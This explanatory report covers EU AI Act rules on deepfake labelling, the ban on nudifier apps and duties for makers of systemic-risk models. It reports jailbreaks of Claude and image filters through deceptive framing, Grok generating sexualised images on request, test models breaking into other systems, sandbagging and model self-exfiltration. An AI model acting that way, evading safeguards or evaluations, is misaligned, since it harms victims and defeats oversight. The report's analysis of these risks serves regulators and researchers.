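The guidelines also set a low threshold for deception. A deepfake may meet it by fooling only one part of the foreseeable audience, such as children or people who know little about AI, whereas the test for chatbots is whether an average member of the audience would realise that they are dealing with AI. There is a strong case for the deepfake test, because fraudsters target those groups. But it also gives companies a reason to label almost everything, and people will soon stop noticing an icon that appears on every second advertisement. The Commission itself warns of "banner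 blindness" with chatbot notices.

### The label and its three icons

People have to be able to notice a label without clicking on anything or using special software, so a deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark. Under the Code, the main element of a visual label is the capital letters "AI", placed on the content or displayed so that they appear to be on it. Signatories add a short spoken notice at the beginning of sound recordings.

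The EU offers a free set of icons, which nobody has to use. PayTechLaw explains when each one is appropriate:

- The basic icon is for any deepfake or published text in which AI was involved, or for use with a custom text label.
- A second icon is for content that AI generated entirely, with no human contribution apart from the prompt.
- A third is for existing human-made content that somebody has partly modified with AI.

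The Commission tested the icons on users, who recognised the basic one better when text accompanied it, according to CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*. Companies that use the two letters alone would therefore be choosing the less recognisable version. Even a viewer who understands that AI made a video may be influenced by what the politician in it appears to say.

The Code describes the label as information about a video's artificial origin, not about its trustworthiness. A labelled video can be accurate, and people can also lie in unlabelled videos filmed with an ordinary camera. If people come to expect labels on all artificial content, they may trust an unlabelled fake more than they did before.

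### Newspapers, satire and private jokes

Publishers must label AI-generated text only if it informs the public about matters of public interest, such as politics, health or the environment. Even then, they don't need a label if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must at least check the facts, and a quick look for spelling mistakes is not enough. If the publisher has an AI system rewrite the article after the editor has approved it, the exception no longer applies. A newspaper whose editors review AI-written articles and take responsibility for them can therefore publish them without a label, but a website that posts them automatically can't. The exception covers only text, so the newspaper must still label a deepfake even if an editor has approved it.

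Art and satire carry a lighter disclosure duty. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer still has to disclose it, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Commission's examples include a film with a digitally rejuvenated actor and a picture that places a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock a decision. Because the work's nature must be "evident", the ordinary rules apply if the audience might not get the joke. They also apply if a work both informs and entertains. This protects viewers from people who call a fake satire only after somebody complains, but satirists have to guess how a regulator would judge their humour.

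The exception for private use matters more in practice, because the Commission expressly extends it to people who spread their deepfakes on social media. An influencer who regularly earns money this way must still label them, and so must a political party whose volunteers make deepfakes on its behalf. But a private individual with a large following can publish a fake speech without breaking Article 50, even if many people believe it is real.

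Another exception covers uses that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, but not chatbots that the public uses to report crimes to the police.

### Who signed the Code

The list of signatories kept growing after the Commission's announcement in July and reached 266 organisations by 18 November, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both.

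The providers that have signed include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with two specialists, Black Forest Labs for images and Synthesia for video avatars. Amazon, Apple, Adobe, TikTok, xAI (which makes the chatbot Grok), the image generator Midjourney and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs have not signed. The signatories probably account for most of the AI content that Europeans see, but they do not include some of the best-known companies in voice cloning and photorealistic images, which are both central to deepfakes.

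The deployers are a more mixed group, including Lufthansa, the fashion house Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania, the European Court of Auditors and many small agencies. The news publishers are mostly Lithuanian and Greek. People who fear deepfakes are hardly worried about organisations like these, and no voluntary code will attract the ones that do worry them.

Companies that didn't sign the Code have the same legal duties. The European Commission warns that they have to prove in some other way that their measures are adequate, and that different authorities may assess them separately. It expects them to compare their measures with the Code point by point and to answer more questions from regulators. Signing doesn't prove compliance, but the authorities will mainly check whether signatories do what the Code describes.

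### From the generator to the repost

If, for example, a political consultancy in Vienna uses a commercial generator to make a clip of the finance minister announcing a freeze on bank withdrawals, the generator's provider must mark both the picture and the sound. If the provider has signed the Code, the file carries digitally signed metadata and a watermark, and the provider offers a free detector for them. If the consultancy instead built its own system from an open model, it would be the provider and would have to add the marks, though it would have little reason to do so if it wanted to deceive voters.

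The consultancy is also the deployer, so it has to put a visible label on the clip. It can't call the clip satire, because a bank freeze is frightening and plausible, and nothing in the clip suggests a joke. If the consultancy doesn't label the clip, the provider's hidden marks are the only remaining sign that it was made with AI.

A news site then copies the clip into an article about the campaign. It didn't use AI to make the clip, so it isn't a deployer and has no duty under Article 50. The Commission "strongly" encourages such sites to preserve marks and labels, and media law or professional rules may require more. Websites routinely convert videos to smaller formats, which may accidentally remove the metadata, but the watermark should survive.

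Finally, a reader trims the clip, cutting off the label in the corner, and posts it. The reader is acting privately, so they don't have to replace the label. The social network isn't a deployer either, because it only distributes the clip. If the network is a very large platform, the Digital Services Act requires it to reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections. The Act lists marking deepfakes prominently as one measure, but platforms have some choice of which measures to use. The list goes further than Article 50 because it covers fakes made with any technology.

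By now the watermark may be the only signal left, and to read it a viewer has to become suspicious, find the right detector and upload the clip. The Commission accepts this and, for hidden marks, interprets the "first exposure" deadline as the moment a person decides to check the content. Most people who scroll past the minister's announcement will never check. Article 50 therefore protects the clip's first audience fairly well if the consultancy is honest, but later viewers depend largely on the platform, which could read the watermark automatically and restore the label.

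### The deadline of 2 December 2026

The extra time for older generators ended on 2 December, the same day the ban on sexual deepfake systems began. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reminded companies that missing marks could now lead to fines. For marking, 2 December probably mattered more than 2 August. Most well-known image generators and chatbots were on the market before August, so their providers could legally leave output unmarked for four more months. The duties to label deepfakes and identify chatbots had applied to systems of any age since August.

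*Életbe lépett az új uniós szabályozás, vége az AI-jal való trükközéseknek* (Gábor, 2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Index, described the new rules as the end of trickery with AI and discussed whether students and businesses should be afraid. Students have no new duty, because the Commission counts AI-written homework as private use. But the chatbot's provider now has to mark longer texts, even if the system is old, and schools are among the institutions that may get access to the detectors. Businesses, however, must label their deepfakes themselves.

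The duties to mark and label AI content won't end deception soon. Nobody has to go back and mark or label pictures and videos made before 2 August 2026. Text on matters of public interest is treated by publication date, so an older AI-written article needs a label if it is first published from that date on without human review. Pictures that older generators produced between August and December may also lack marks. This material will stay in circulation for years, alongside the output of private users and unmarked open models. Finding a mark is good evidence that AI was involved, but failing to find one doesn't show that a picture is real.

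## Sexual imagery: the ban that began on 2 December 2026

The AI Act's ban on sexual deepfakes took effect on 2 December 2026, four months after AP's 31 July headline about a crackdown on "illicit imagery". Until then, a company could sell an app that undresses people in photographs without engaging in one of the Act's prohibited practices, although it may well have broken other laws.

These apps, known as nudifiers, require only an email address to register and an ordinary portrait to work from, and the first few pictures are free, according to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026). The software generates a plausible body and fits it to the face, so the image shows nothing of the person's real body.

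### The Grok affair

A few weeks after the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress strangers in photos. A user might reply to a woman's photo by asking Grok to put her in a bikini, and the altered picture would appear publicly under her post.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 pictures from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had posted on X over eleven days from 29 December. It classed about 65 percent as sexualised, which scales up to some 3 million pictures. It also estimated that about 23,000 showed children, but that figure depends on only about 100 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could move it by a fifth in either direction. A more cautious count by The New York Times found 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women in nine days.

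Neither estimate measures how many pictures would fall under the new ban. The campaign group's count included pictures of people in swimwear and underwear, and the group didn't examine the users' requests, so it couldn't tell how many pictures showed real people who had not consented. But even a small fraction of 3 million pictures in eleven days would mean many victims.

In January, X limited the feature to paying subscribers, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. On 26 January, the Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act to find out whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's image tools. The case concerns X's duties as a platform, so the Commission could bring it without a new ban. The Commission's 2 December announcement didn't include a decision on X.

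Lawmakers were already rewriting the AI Act, so they could add a ban without waiting for a new law. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* gives much of the credit to Michael McNamara, an Irish member who led Parliament's work on the AI Omnibus. The political agreement of 7 May kept the ban, and it began to apply less than a year after the Grok affair, which is fast for EU law.

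### What the two bans cover

Article 5 of the Act now bans certain AI systems that generate or manipulate either of two kinds of material. The first is realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The second is child sexual abuse material, which the Act defines by reference to a 2011 EU directive.

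| | Intimate material | Child sexual abuse material |
|---|---|---|
| Who appears in it | An identifiable real person | A child, even a wholly synthetic one |
| Does consent make it lawful? | Yes, if the person shown gives it explicitly | No |
| Main exceptions | Medical diagnosis and treatment of a patient who cannot consent | Uses that national law permits, such as police work and safety testing |

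The exception for testing matters because a company can't find out whether its filter stops child abuse material unless somebody tries to get past it. Without the exception, those testers might break the ban themselves.

The ban covers intimate material, including sound recordings, only if the person's face, voice or body looks or sounds credible. The setting doesn't have to be credible, so the ban covers a lifelike nude of a real politician on the moon but not a crude cartoon. It doesn't cover a nude of an invented adult, although a business that publishes one may have to label it because the Commission reads "deepfake" broadly.

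The European Parliament and Council of the EU also exclude from the ban realistic pictures of partly naked people if no intimate parts are visible and the person isn't engaged in sexually explicit activity. The ban therefore doesn't cover a fake picture of a real woman in an ordinary bikini, however humiliating it may be for her, or much of what alarmed people about Grok. One reason for drawing the line there is that shops use similar technology to let customers try on clothes, including swimwear. But those customers upload their own pictures, whereas strangers uploaded the pictures of the women on X, and lawmakers could have used that difference to write a wider rule.

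Editing a picture that is already intimate breaks the ban only if the edit exposes more of the body or changes the nature of the sexual activity. Brightening the picture or replacing its background does not break the ban, even if the person in the picture objects.

### Providers, deployers and private users

A provider may not put a system on the EU market if its intended purpose is to make the banned material. A system with another purpose falls under the ban only if it both lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification.

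This second rule covers general image generators. It requires companies to keep users from making nude images of real people without their consent, or of children. The law still allows companies to build software that can produce nudity, which has legitimate uses in art and medicine.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make the banned material. An advertising agency that makes car pictures with a badly protected generator doesn't break it, and neither does one whose generator produces a nude by accident. If an employee deliberately bypasses the safeguards of a well-protected generator to undress a celebrity in a campaign image, the agency can't blame the generator's maker.

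The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* states that nobody may use such systems in the EU. The legal text is narrower. It bans use only by deployers, which doesn't include private individuals. If a pupil uses an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate, the company that supplied the app violates the AI Act. The pupil doesn't, but may have committed a crime under national law.

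### What counts as an adequate safeguard

Adding a filter does not make a system legal if its purpose is to undress people without their consent, though safeguards do help a provider whose system has a lawful purpose. News reports on 2 December shortened the rule in a way that could mislead. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, wrote that providers may not market such systems unless they have "adequate technical safeguards", which suggests that a filter could make a nudifier legal.

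In a recital, the lawmakers list measures that could count. Developers can remove sexual images from the training data or train the model to refuse certain requests. While people use the system, providers can check what they type and scan each picture before it appears. Providers can also look for patterns of abuse, restrict what users may do and act on complaints.

No single measure on the list is compulsory. According to the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of it. The binding article is stricter and requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. If users make a million attempts to undress people and a filter stops 99.9 percent of them, 1,000 pictures still get through. The company could argue that it has sufficiently reduced the likelihood, but a regulator could doubt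 that the filter reliably prevents the material. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that courts read the articles in the light of the recitals, so the company would have a serious argument.

Companies can fairly object that this is vague for a rule that carries the Act's highest fines. Lawmakers answer that the safeguards need only be reasonable for the system in question, and that a fixed list of filters would quickly go out of date. That is a good reason for a flexible law, but it makes guidance more urgent. The Commission published only draft guidelines on the day the ban began, with comments open until 8 January 2027, so a careful company had to work out for itself how good its filter must be.

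### A nudifier hosted outside the EU

In principle, the easiest case is a company with no office in Europe that runs a website that digitally undresses people in uploaded photographs and accepts European customers. The Act applies to foreign providers that serve the EU market, and this company built its product for the banned purpose.

The company might reply that it built the site for consenting adults. But under the recital, a system made for intimate pictures of real people should have a way to collect the depicted person's consent reliably and to prove it. A box in which the user confirms that the person agreed does neither, because it records only the word of the user, who has a reason to lie.

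Real sites rely on such a box, according to an audit by Alexios Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz. They reported on 2 December that nine of the ten most popular nudifier sites remained accessible from at least two EU countries (Mantzarlis, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, 2026). They uploaded a lifelike, AI-generated picture of a woman to each site. Eight of the ten removed clothing, and six undressed her completely without payment, according to *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a WIRED report. Shultz called the ban "a recommendation, rather than a prohibition".

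The test was ethical because it had no victim, but that also meant it didn't produce the banned material, which has to show a real person. It did show that the sites would undress a convincing picture without checking who was in it, which is the failure the law targets. The date is a bigger limitation, because an audit on the ban's first day can show that companies didn't shut down voluntarily, but not whether authorities will make them.

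The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Green members of the European Parliament commissioned the research. The only site that appeared to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law. This is consistent with the objection that the ban will mostly affect companies that a European authority can reach.

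Some national authorities aren't ready either. The Austrian party Grüne (2026) complained that Austria still had not named an authority by 2 December. Ireland's AI Office was five months old. National authorities are responsible for most independent nudifiers, so Brussels can't simply fill these gaps.

Authorities can act against a site without catching its owner. EU product-safety law, which also applies to AI systems, lets them order internet companies to restrict access to a website as a last resort if the product poses a serious risk. A blocked site can return under a new address, and determined users can get round a block. But nudifiers depend on casual customers, many of whom will probably give up if the site is hard to find or pay for.

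The Commission started with the companies that bring in those customers, sending requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta on 2 December. It asked whether they had assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and how they keep users, including minors, from finding or downloading illegal apps. The requests rely on the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act, and do not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) calls on the EU to go further and make payment providers, hosting companies and domain registrars check whom they serve. The Greens also named Visa and Mastercard in their statement. If these companies cut off a nudifier, the site loses its income wherever its owner lives, so this approach is more promising than trying to fine an owner whose address is unknown.

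### A chatbot whose filter fails

A well-known image-generating chatbot normally refuses to undress people, but a user finds a wording that gets past the filter and makes a nude image of a colleague.

The chatbot's maker has not necessarily broken the ban, because it didn't intend the product for this and one strange result isn't a reproducible outcome. Its case would be weaker if the same wording worked every time, or if the wording was a small variation on a trick people had been sharing for months. Providers are expected by law to plan for foreseeable attempts to get round their safeguards.

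The company's response matters just as much, because the article also requires safeguards to correct observed or reported misuse. The company has a good defence if it closes the gap within days of the colleague's complaint, but it would have trouble calling its safeguards adequate if the trick still worked months later. A company that runs the chatbot on its own servers can fix the fault for all users at once and, as far as privacy law allows, watch for repeated attempts, so it will find it hard to argue that it lacked the means to correct the problem.

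The Grok affair would have been a much clearer case if the ban had applied at the time, at least for pictures that showed intimate parts. Users didn't need an unusual trick to make them, the pictures appeared in public, and X could see that thousands of people were making the same request.

### A downloadable model that somebody alters

Open models are the hardest case. For example, a research group could publish an image generator with a filter against nudity for anyone to download. A user could then retrain it on pornographic images until it produces convincing nudes of real people.

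The research group is responsible only for what its system does without significant technical modification. Retraining a model is probably significant. Deleting one line of code to switch off the filter probably isn't, so a publisher whose filter is this easy to remove could break the ban even though a user had to remove it. Many real cases will fall between these two, and the article doesn't define which modifications are significant.

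Like the marking duty, the bans apply only to finished systems, so a group that publishes just the trained model can argue that it is exempt. The lawmakers clearly had open releases in mind, because the recital tells authorities to consider how a provider distributes its system when judging whether the provider corrected misuse. A publisher can improve the next version and warn people about the old one, but it can't fix copies on other people's computers.

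If the user puts the altered generator online under their own name, they become its provider, and their product has a forbidden purpose. But if they only use it privately, they are neither a provider nor a deployer, and the AI Act doesn't cover what they do. Shultz and colleagues had asked in October for the rules to cover both the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" pages, which show a named person's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudifier. Such a page isn't an AI system, so the bans don't clearly apply to it.

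Lawmakers could have closed the gap by making publishers responsible for every later change to their models, but that would have deterred most people, including researchers and artists, from publishing image models. They accepted that the AI Act would not cover some private abuse and left it to criminal law.

### Platforms, criminal law and privacy

The AI Act regulates the AI tools used to make sexual images. It does not require anyone to take down an image of a colleague or classmate once it is circulating.

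That is mainly a matter for the Digital Services Act. Platforms must let people report illegal content and deal with the reports, and very large platforms must also reduce the risk that such content spreads. Shultz and colleagues criticise these rules because they depend on victims to find the pictures, and because the strictest duties don't apply to the small, often offshore sites that host most of them. The EU sets no fixed deadline for removal, while the United States and the United Kingdom now require platforms to remove such pictures within 48 hours.

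Shultz and colleagues' own study shows how hard the problem is to measure. They searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites and found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. The 46 women are about one in six female members. However, they found manipulated pictures still online for only eight members, all women. Most of the other results were gateway pages, requests on forums or search entries for content that was no longer there. Eight is the better estimate of how many members had a fake picture online at the time, though it is probably too low, because a search by name can't find pictures that nobody labelled with a name. A search for a victim's name may still show a pornographic site's address after authorities have seized it, so Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove such entries automatically.

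Criminal law applies to the person who makes or shares a picture. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires every country to punish people who create and publish fake material showing someone in sexually explicit activity without their consent, if it is likely to cause serious harm. Countries have until June 2027 to put this into national law. The directive sets a minimum, so whether it is a crime to make such a picture without publishing it depends on the country. EU law has required criminal penalties for child sexual abuse material since long before the AI Act. If the same conduct violates both the AI Act and criminal law, authorities must respect the rule against punishing someone twice for the same offence.

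Data protection law applies because a recognisable photograph is personal data. A company that feeds one into a nudifier needs a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and it's hard to imagine one other than the person's consent. In February 2026 the Irish privacy regulator opened its own GDPR inquiry into X over Grok. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which the EU's privacy regulators adopted jointly in September, add that a very large platform that finds a systemic risk will probably also have to carry out a formal privacy assessment. Both the GDPR and the AI Act largely exempt purely private use, so neither law helps much against a single user at home.

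The European Commission says a victim can complain about the tool to the responsible authority or go directly to court. It has opened an online complaint form for systems that the AI Office supervises. Its announcement on 2 December did not name any nudifier company under investigation. If a victim's picture is already online, reporting it to the platform and the police is likely to be more useful at first, because a successful case against the app would stop new pictures but leave the existing one online.

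## Hacking: what makers of the most capable models must do

If a gang uses a chatbot to break into a hospital's computers, finding the gang is still a job for the police. Under the AI Act, the AI Office checks whether the company that made the model behind the chatbot had foreseen that the model could help with such an attack and had done enough to prevent it.

Hackers already use models in this way. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to run a series of break-ins. *When AI Agents Attack* (2026), a paper by Csernatoni and Pawlak for the think tank Carnegie Europe, recounts how the hackers got past the safeguards by presenting the break-ins as legitimate cybersecurity work. Claude then carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the operation without human guidance. The Act's duties also cover models that escape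 human control, a danger that drew attention in summer 2026 when models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems.

These duties apply only to models with systemic risk, whose abilities could cause harm that spreads through the many products built on them.

### Which models count

The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its developer used more than 10^25 additions and multiplications (a one followed by 25 zeros) to train it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that lawmakers needed only one threshold because this total rises with both the size of the model and the amount of training data.

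A common rule of thumb gives a good estimate of the computation used to train a model. For each token of training text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) to process the token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 operations, or 9 × 10^24, which is just under the threshold of 10^25. With 20 trillion tokens, the total rises to 1.2 × 10^25 and exceeds the threshold. The developer of the smaller project must also count the operations used for fine-tuning and for producing artificial training data. If these add more than 10^24 operations, the model crosses the threshold.

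The Commission uses a much lower figure, 10^23, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. It also looks at what the model can do, so these rules don't cover a chess program, however much computation went into it.

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the higher threshold or learning that it will. Developers book their computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate, before the main training run, whether a model will cross the threshold. The AI Office may therefore learn about a model well before it has been trained.

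The company can argue in its notification that the model isn't among the most advanced despite its training compute. This argument should become easier to make for models just above 10^25 as the leading ones improve, because the Commission doesn't treat "most advanced" as a fixed level. But the company has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while officials consider the argument. It also can't argue that its safeguards have removed the danger, because the Commission holds that such a model still poses systemic risks and that the safeguards are part of managing them.

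The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It has had this power since August 2025, a year longer than the power to fine. Designation matters because better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computation, and a general-purpose model that is unusually good at hacking could be dangerous well below 10^25. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

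### From Article 55 to the safety code

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to test them, including by attacking them as an adversary would. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The article doesn't set a minimum number of tests or a maximum level of risk.

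For that, most companies use the safety code, which is separate from the code on marking and labelling. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the process in ten commitments. Signatories first write a framework explaining how they will manage their models' risks. They give the AI Office an unredacted copy and review the framework at least once a year.

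**Identifying the risks.** Every signatory has to examine four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- manipulation of large populations or of important decision-makers

Cyber offence means "large-scale sophisticated" attacks, so a model that helps someone guess a neighbour's password does not raise this risk. A model can raise it by helping experts do more damage or by letting beginners do what only experts could before. For each danger, the company writes scenarios of how things might go wrong.

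Signatories must also consider a longer list of possible risks, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The December bans apply only to finished systems, so this requirement partly covers the models those systems are built on, though only the most capable ones.

**Evaluating the model.** A company that puts too little effort into testing its model will underestimate the model's abilities. Signatories must match the skills and tools of the attackers they expect, and give their testers access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also reduce the chance that the model detects the test and deliberately performs badly (sandbagging). Samwald and colleagues consider 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations.

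The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic unveiled in April 2026. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises and was the first to complete a simulated 32-step break-in. It struggled against a well-protected network with active defenders. A high score in an undefended test environment is therefore a warning, but it doesn't show that the model could take down a well-run power grid.

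Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already passed the process, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is generous, but the market for such testing is young, and the Commission has said it will take that into account.

**Setting an acceptable level.** Signatories then estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. They may use either numbers or a word such as "moderate", so different companies' estimates are hard to compare. They define tiers of risk, mainly by what the model can do, and state which safeguards each tier requires. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities, so that the company plans for those abilities in advance. If the risk is not acceptable after adding a safety margin, the company may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

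This is the weakest part of the scheme, because each company writes the scale by which it judges itself. The scheme left the scale open because nobody had an agreed measure of hacking risk in 2025, and a fixed limit might have been out of date within a year. Companies have to justify their scale to the AI Office, but an official who finds a company's limit too lax can't point to a number in the law that the company has exceeded.

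**Adding safeguards.** A company can use many of the same safeguards as for sexual imagery, such as filtering the training data and teaching the model to refuse requests, and it can also release the model in stages. The safeguards have to withstand people trying to break them, for example with deceptive prompts like those used against Claude's safeguards in 2025. They must also suit the method of release, because a company can't cut off people who have downloaded its model.

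Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The report includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials don't have to rely on summaries. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 working days late, as long as it first sends an interim version with the main reasons. Companies generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

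### Protecting the model from theft

Anyone who copies a model's parameters can run the model without its maker's monitoring. Signatories must therefore keep a register of every copy, encrypt the files, limit who can reach them and check the background of staff with access. They must also guard against the model itself. Samwald and colleagues count a model that copies itself out of secure storage as an insider threat, like a disgruntled employee, and prescribe closed test environments to prevent such copying.

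The code describes one type of attacker in detail: a group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend, but no existing access to the company. Foreign intelligence services have far greater resources. Signatories must also plan for "other expected threat actors", and the maker of a model like Mythos would struggle to argue that these don't include foreign spies. But the code doesn't describe these other attackers in similar detail, so it is less clear how strong the defences against them must be.

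These security rules don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download, since a thief would gain little. They also end when a company publishes its own model's parameters, but the company must first show that open release is an acceptable risk.

### How fast companies must report incidents

Article 55 sets no number of days for reporting serious incidents. The safety code does, and the time depends on the harm:

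| What the model's involvement led to | First report due after the company learns of that involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft or escape of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

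A company has two days to report after learning that criminals used its model to wreck the control system of a waterworks, and five days if they used it to break into a bank's customer database. The deadlines also apply if the company has good reason to suspect that its model was involved, and indirect involvement is enough.

The first report covers basic facts such as the dates, the harm, the victims and the chain of events, and a full analysis of the cause can come later. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Samwald and colleagues state that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to send one.

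The deadlines depend on what the company knows, so a company that watches its users closely will have to report more than one that doesn't. The code partly corrects for this by requiring signatories to follow police and media reports, research and incident databases. But a company whose model runs on thousands of other people's computers will still miss many incidents.

Companies have no separate deadline for reporting near misses. A company that catches its model preparing an attack and stops it in time may have to revise its risk assessment. It must also include related near misses when it reports an actual incident. The lack of a deadline is a pity, because airlines and nuclear plants have learnt a lot from near misses.

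### Who signed, and what happens to those who didn't

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a web page the European Commission keeps up to date, listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are small European companies, and the safety chapter matters only to the few signatories that make models with systemic risk. Three leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are not on the list.

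Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must prove in other ways that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules. On hacking, it is therefore in the same position as a full signatory.

Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, complained of legal uncertainties and said the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", ITPro reported. Kaplan had a point about the level of detail, since Article 55 of the Act mentions neither risk tiers nor background checks. But the Act expressly allows companies to comply by means other than the code. Meta later signed the marking code, which suggests it doesn't reject all voluntary codes.

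Meta, which refused to sign this code, still has its legal duties, must justify its own measures and can expect more questions, much like a company that refuses the marking code. The Commission warns that it may also ask non-signatories for access to their models more often. It may reduce the fine of a signatory that has kept to the code.

Otherwise the advantage of signing is mainly practical, because a signatory knows roughly which documents the Office expects. A company that doesn't sign the code has more freedom, including over reporting deadlines, but it has to defend its own reading of "without undue delay".

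### The struggle for access to Mythos

In the spring of 2026, the AI Office knew that Anthropic had built a model that was exceptionally good at hacking, but it could not force the company to let anyone in Brussels examine it. Anthropic had announced in April that it would not make the model, Mythos Preview, generally available because it could find and exploit unknown security holes in every major operating system and web browser. Instead, the company shared it with selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The first participants included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft.

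This was a cautious decision, and staged release is one of the safeguards in the safety code. But it left the EU's institutions without access, and no European institution could see what Mythos had found. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several governments demanded access after learning that Mythos had found holes in systems that European banks and public services rely on.

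The Commission wanted access for EU bodies, above all ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In early May, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA representatives, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told a parliamentary committee that talks with Anthropic had not led to access.

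OpenAI saw an opportunity, and that month George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led its discussions with governments, wrote to the Commission to offer access to a new model with similar abilities. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said the Commission would make sure to get access to Mythos "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August.

Anthropic made its own offer after a meeting with the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would be the first EU agency to get the Mythos model. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* described talks about how ENISA could use it securely. The two sides also had to agree how much of the EU's systems Anthropic could see while European bodies used the model, according to heise's *Anthropic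 opens Mythos*. That concern is reasonable, because an agency that uses a company's model to search its own network for vulnerabilities may reveal them to that company.

A temporary US order then suspended Anthropic's strongest models, interrupting access worldwide. Accounts differ on when ENISA gained access. In July, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* that the agency already had restricted access. Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that the Commission confirmed this only on 10 September, when a spokesperson said ENISA had received Mythos 5. The later date is more reliable because it comes from an official statement. By then ENISA also had two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6-Astra. Techzine reported that it did not have Mythos 5.1, the newest version of Anthropic's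 model.

The new powers may not explain the confirmation, even though it came less than six weeks after they began. Anthropic had made its offer two months before the Commission could compel anything, and the US order may explain part of the delay. Regnier publicly credited "constructive collaboration". Knowing that the powers would start in August may well have made Anthropic more willing to talk, but nothing the two sides have published proves it.

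ENISA, which doesn't enforce the AI Act, can use Mythos to learn what attackers may soon be able to do and to help Europeans repair their systems. The AI Office has to judge whether Anthropic has managed the risks properly, and for that it might need the version with the fewest safeguards, the results of earlier tests and a say in how new tests run. A company is unlikely to volunteer all of that to an authority that can fine it, which is why the power to compel access is valuable to the AI Office. According to Bertuzzi, OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred to work with the UK's AI Security Institute because it has no regulatory power.

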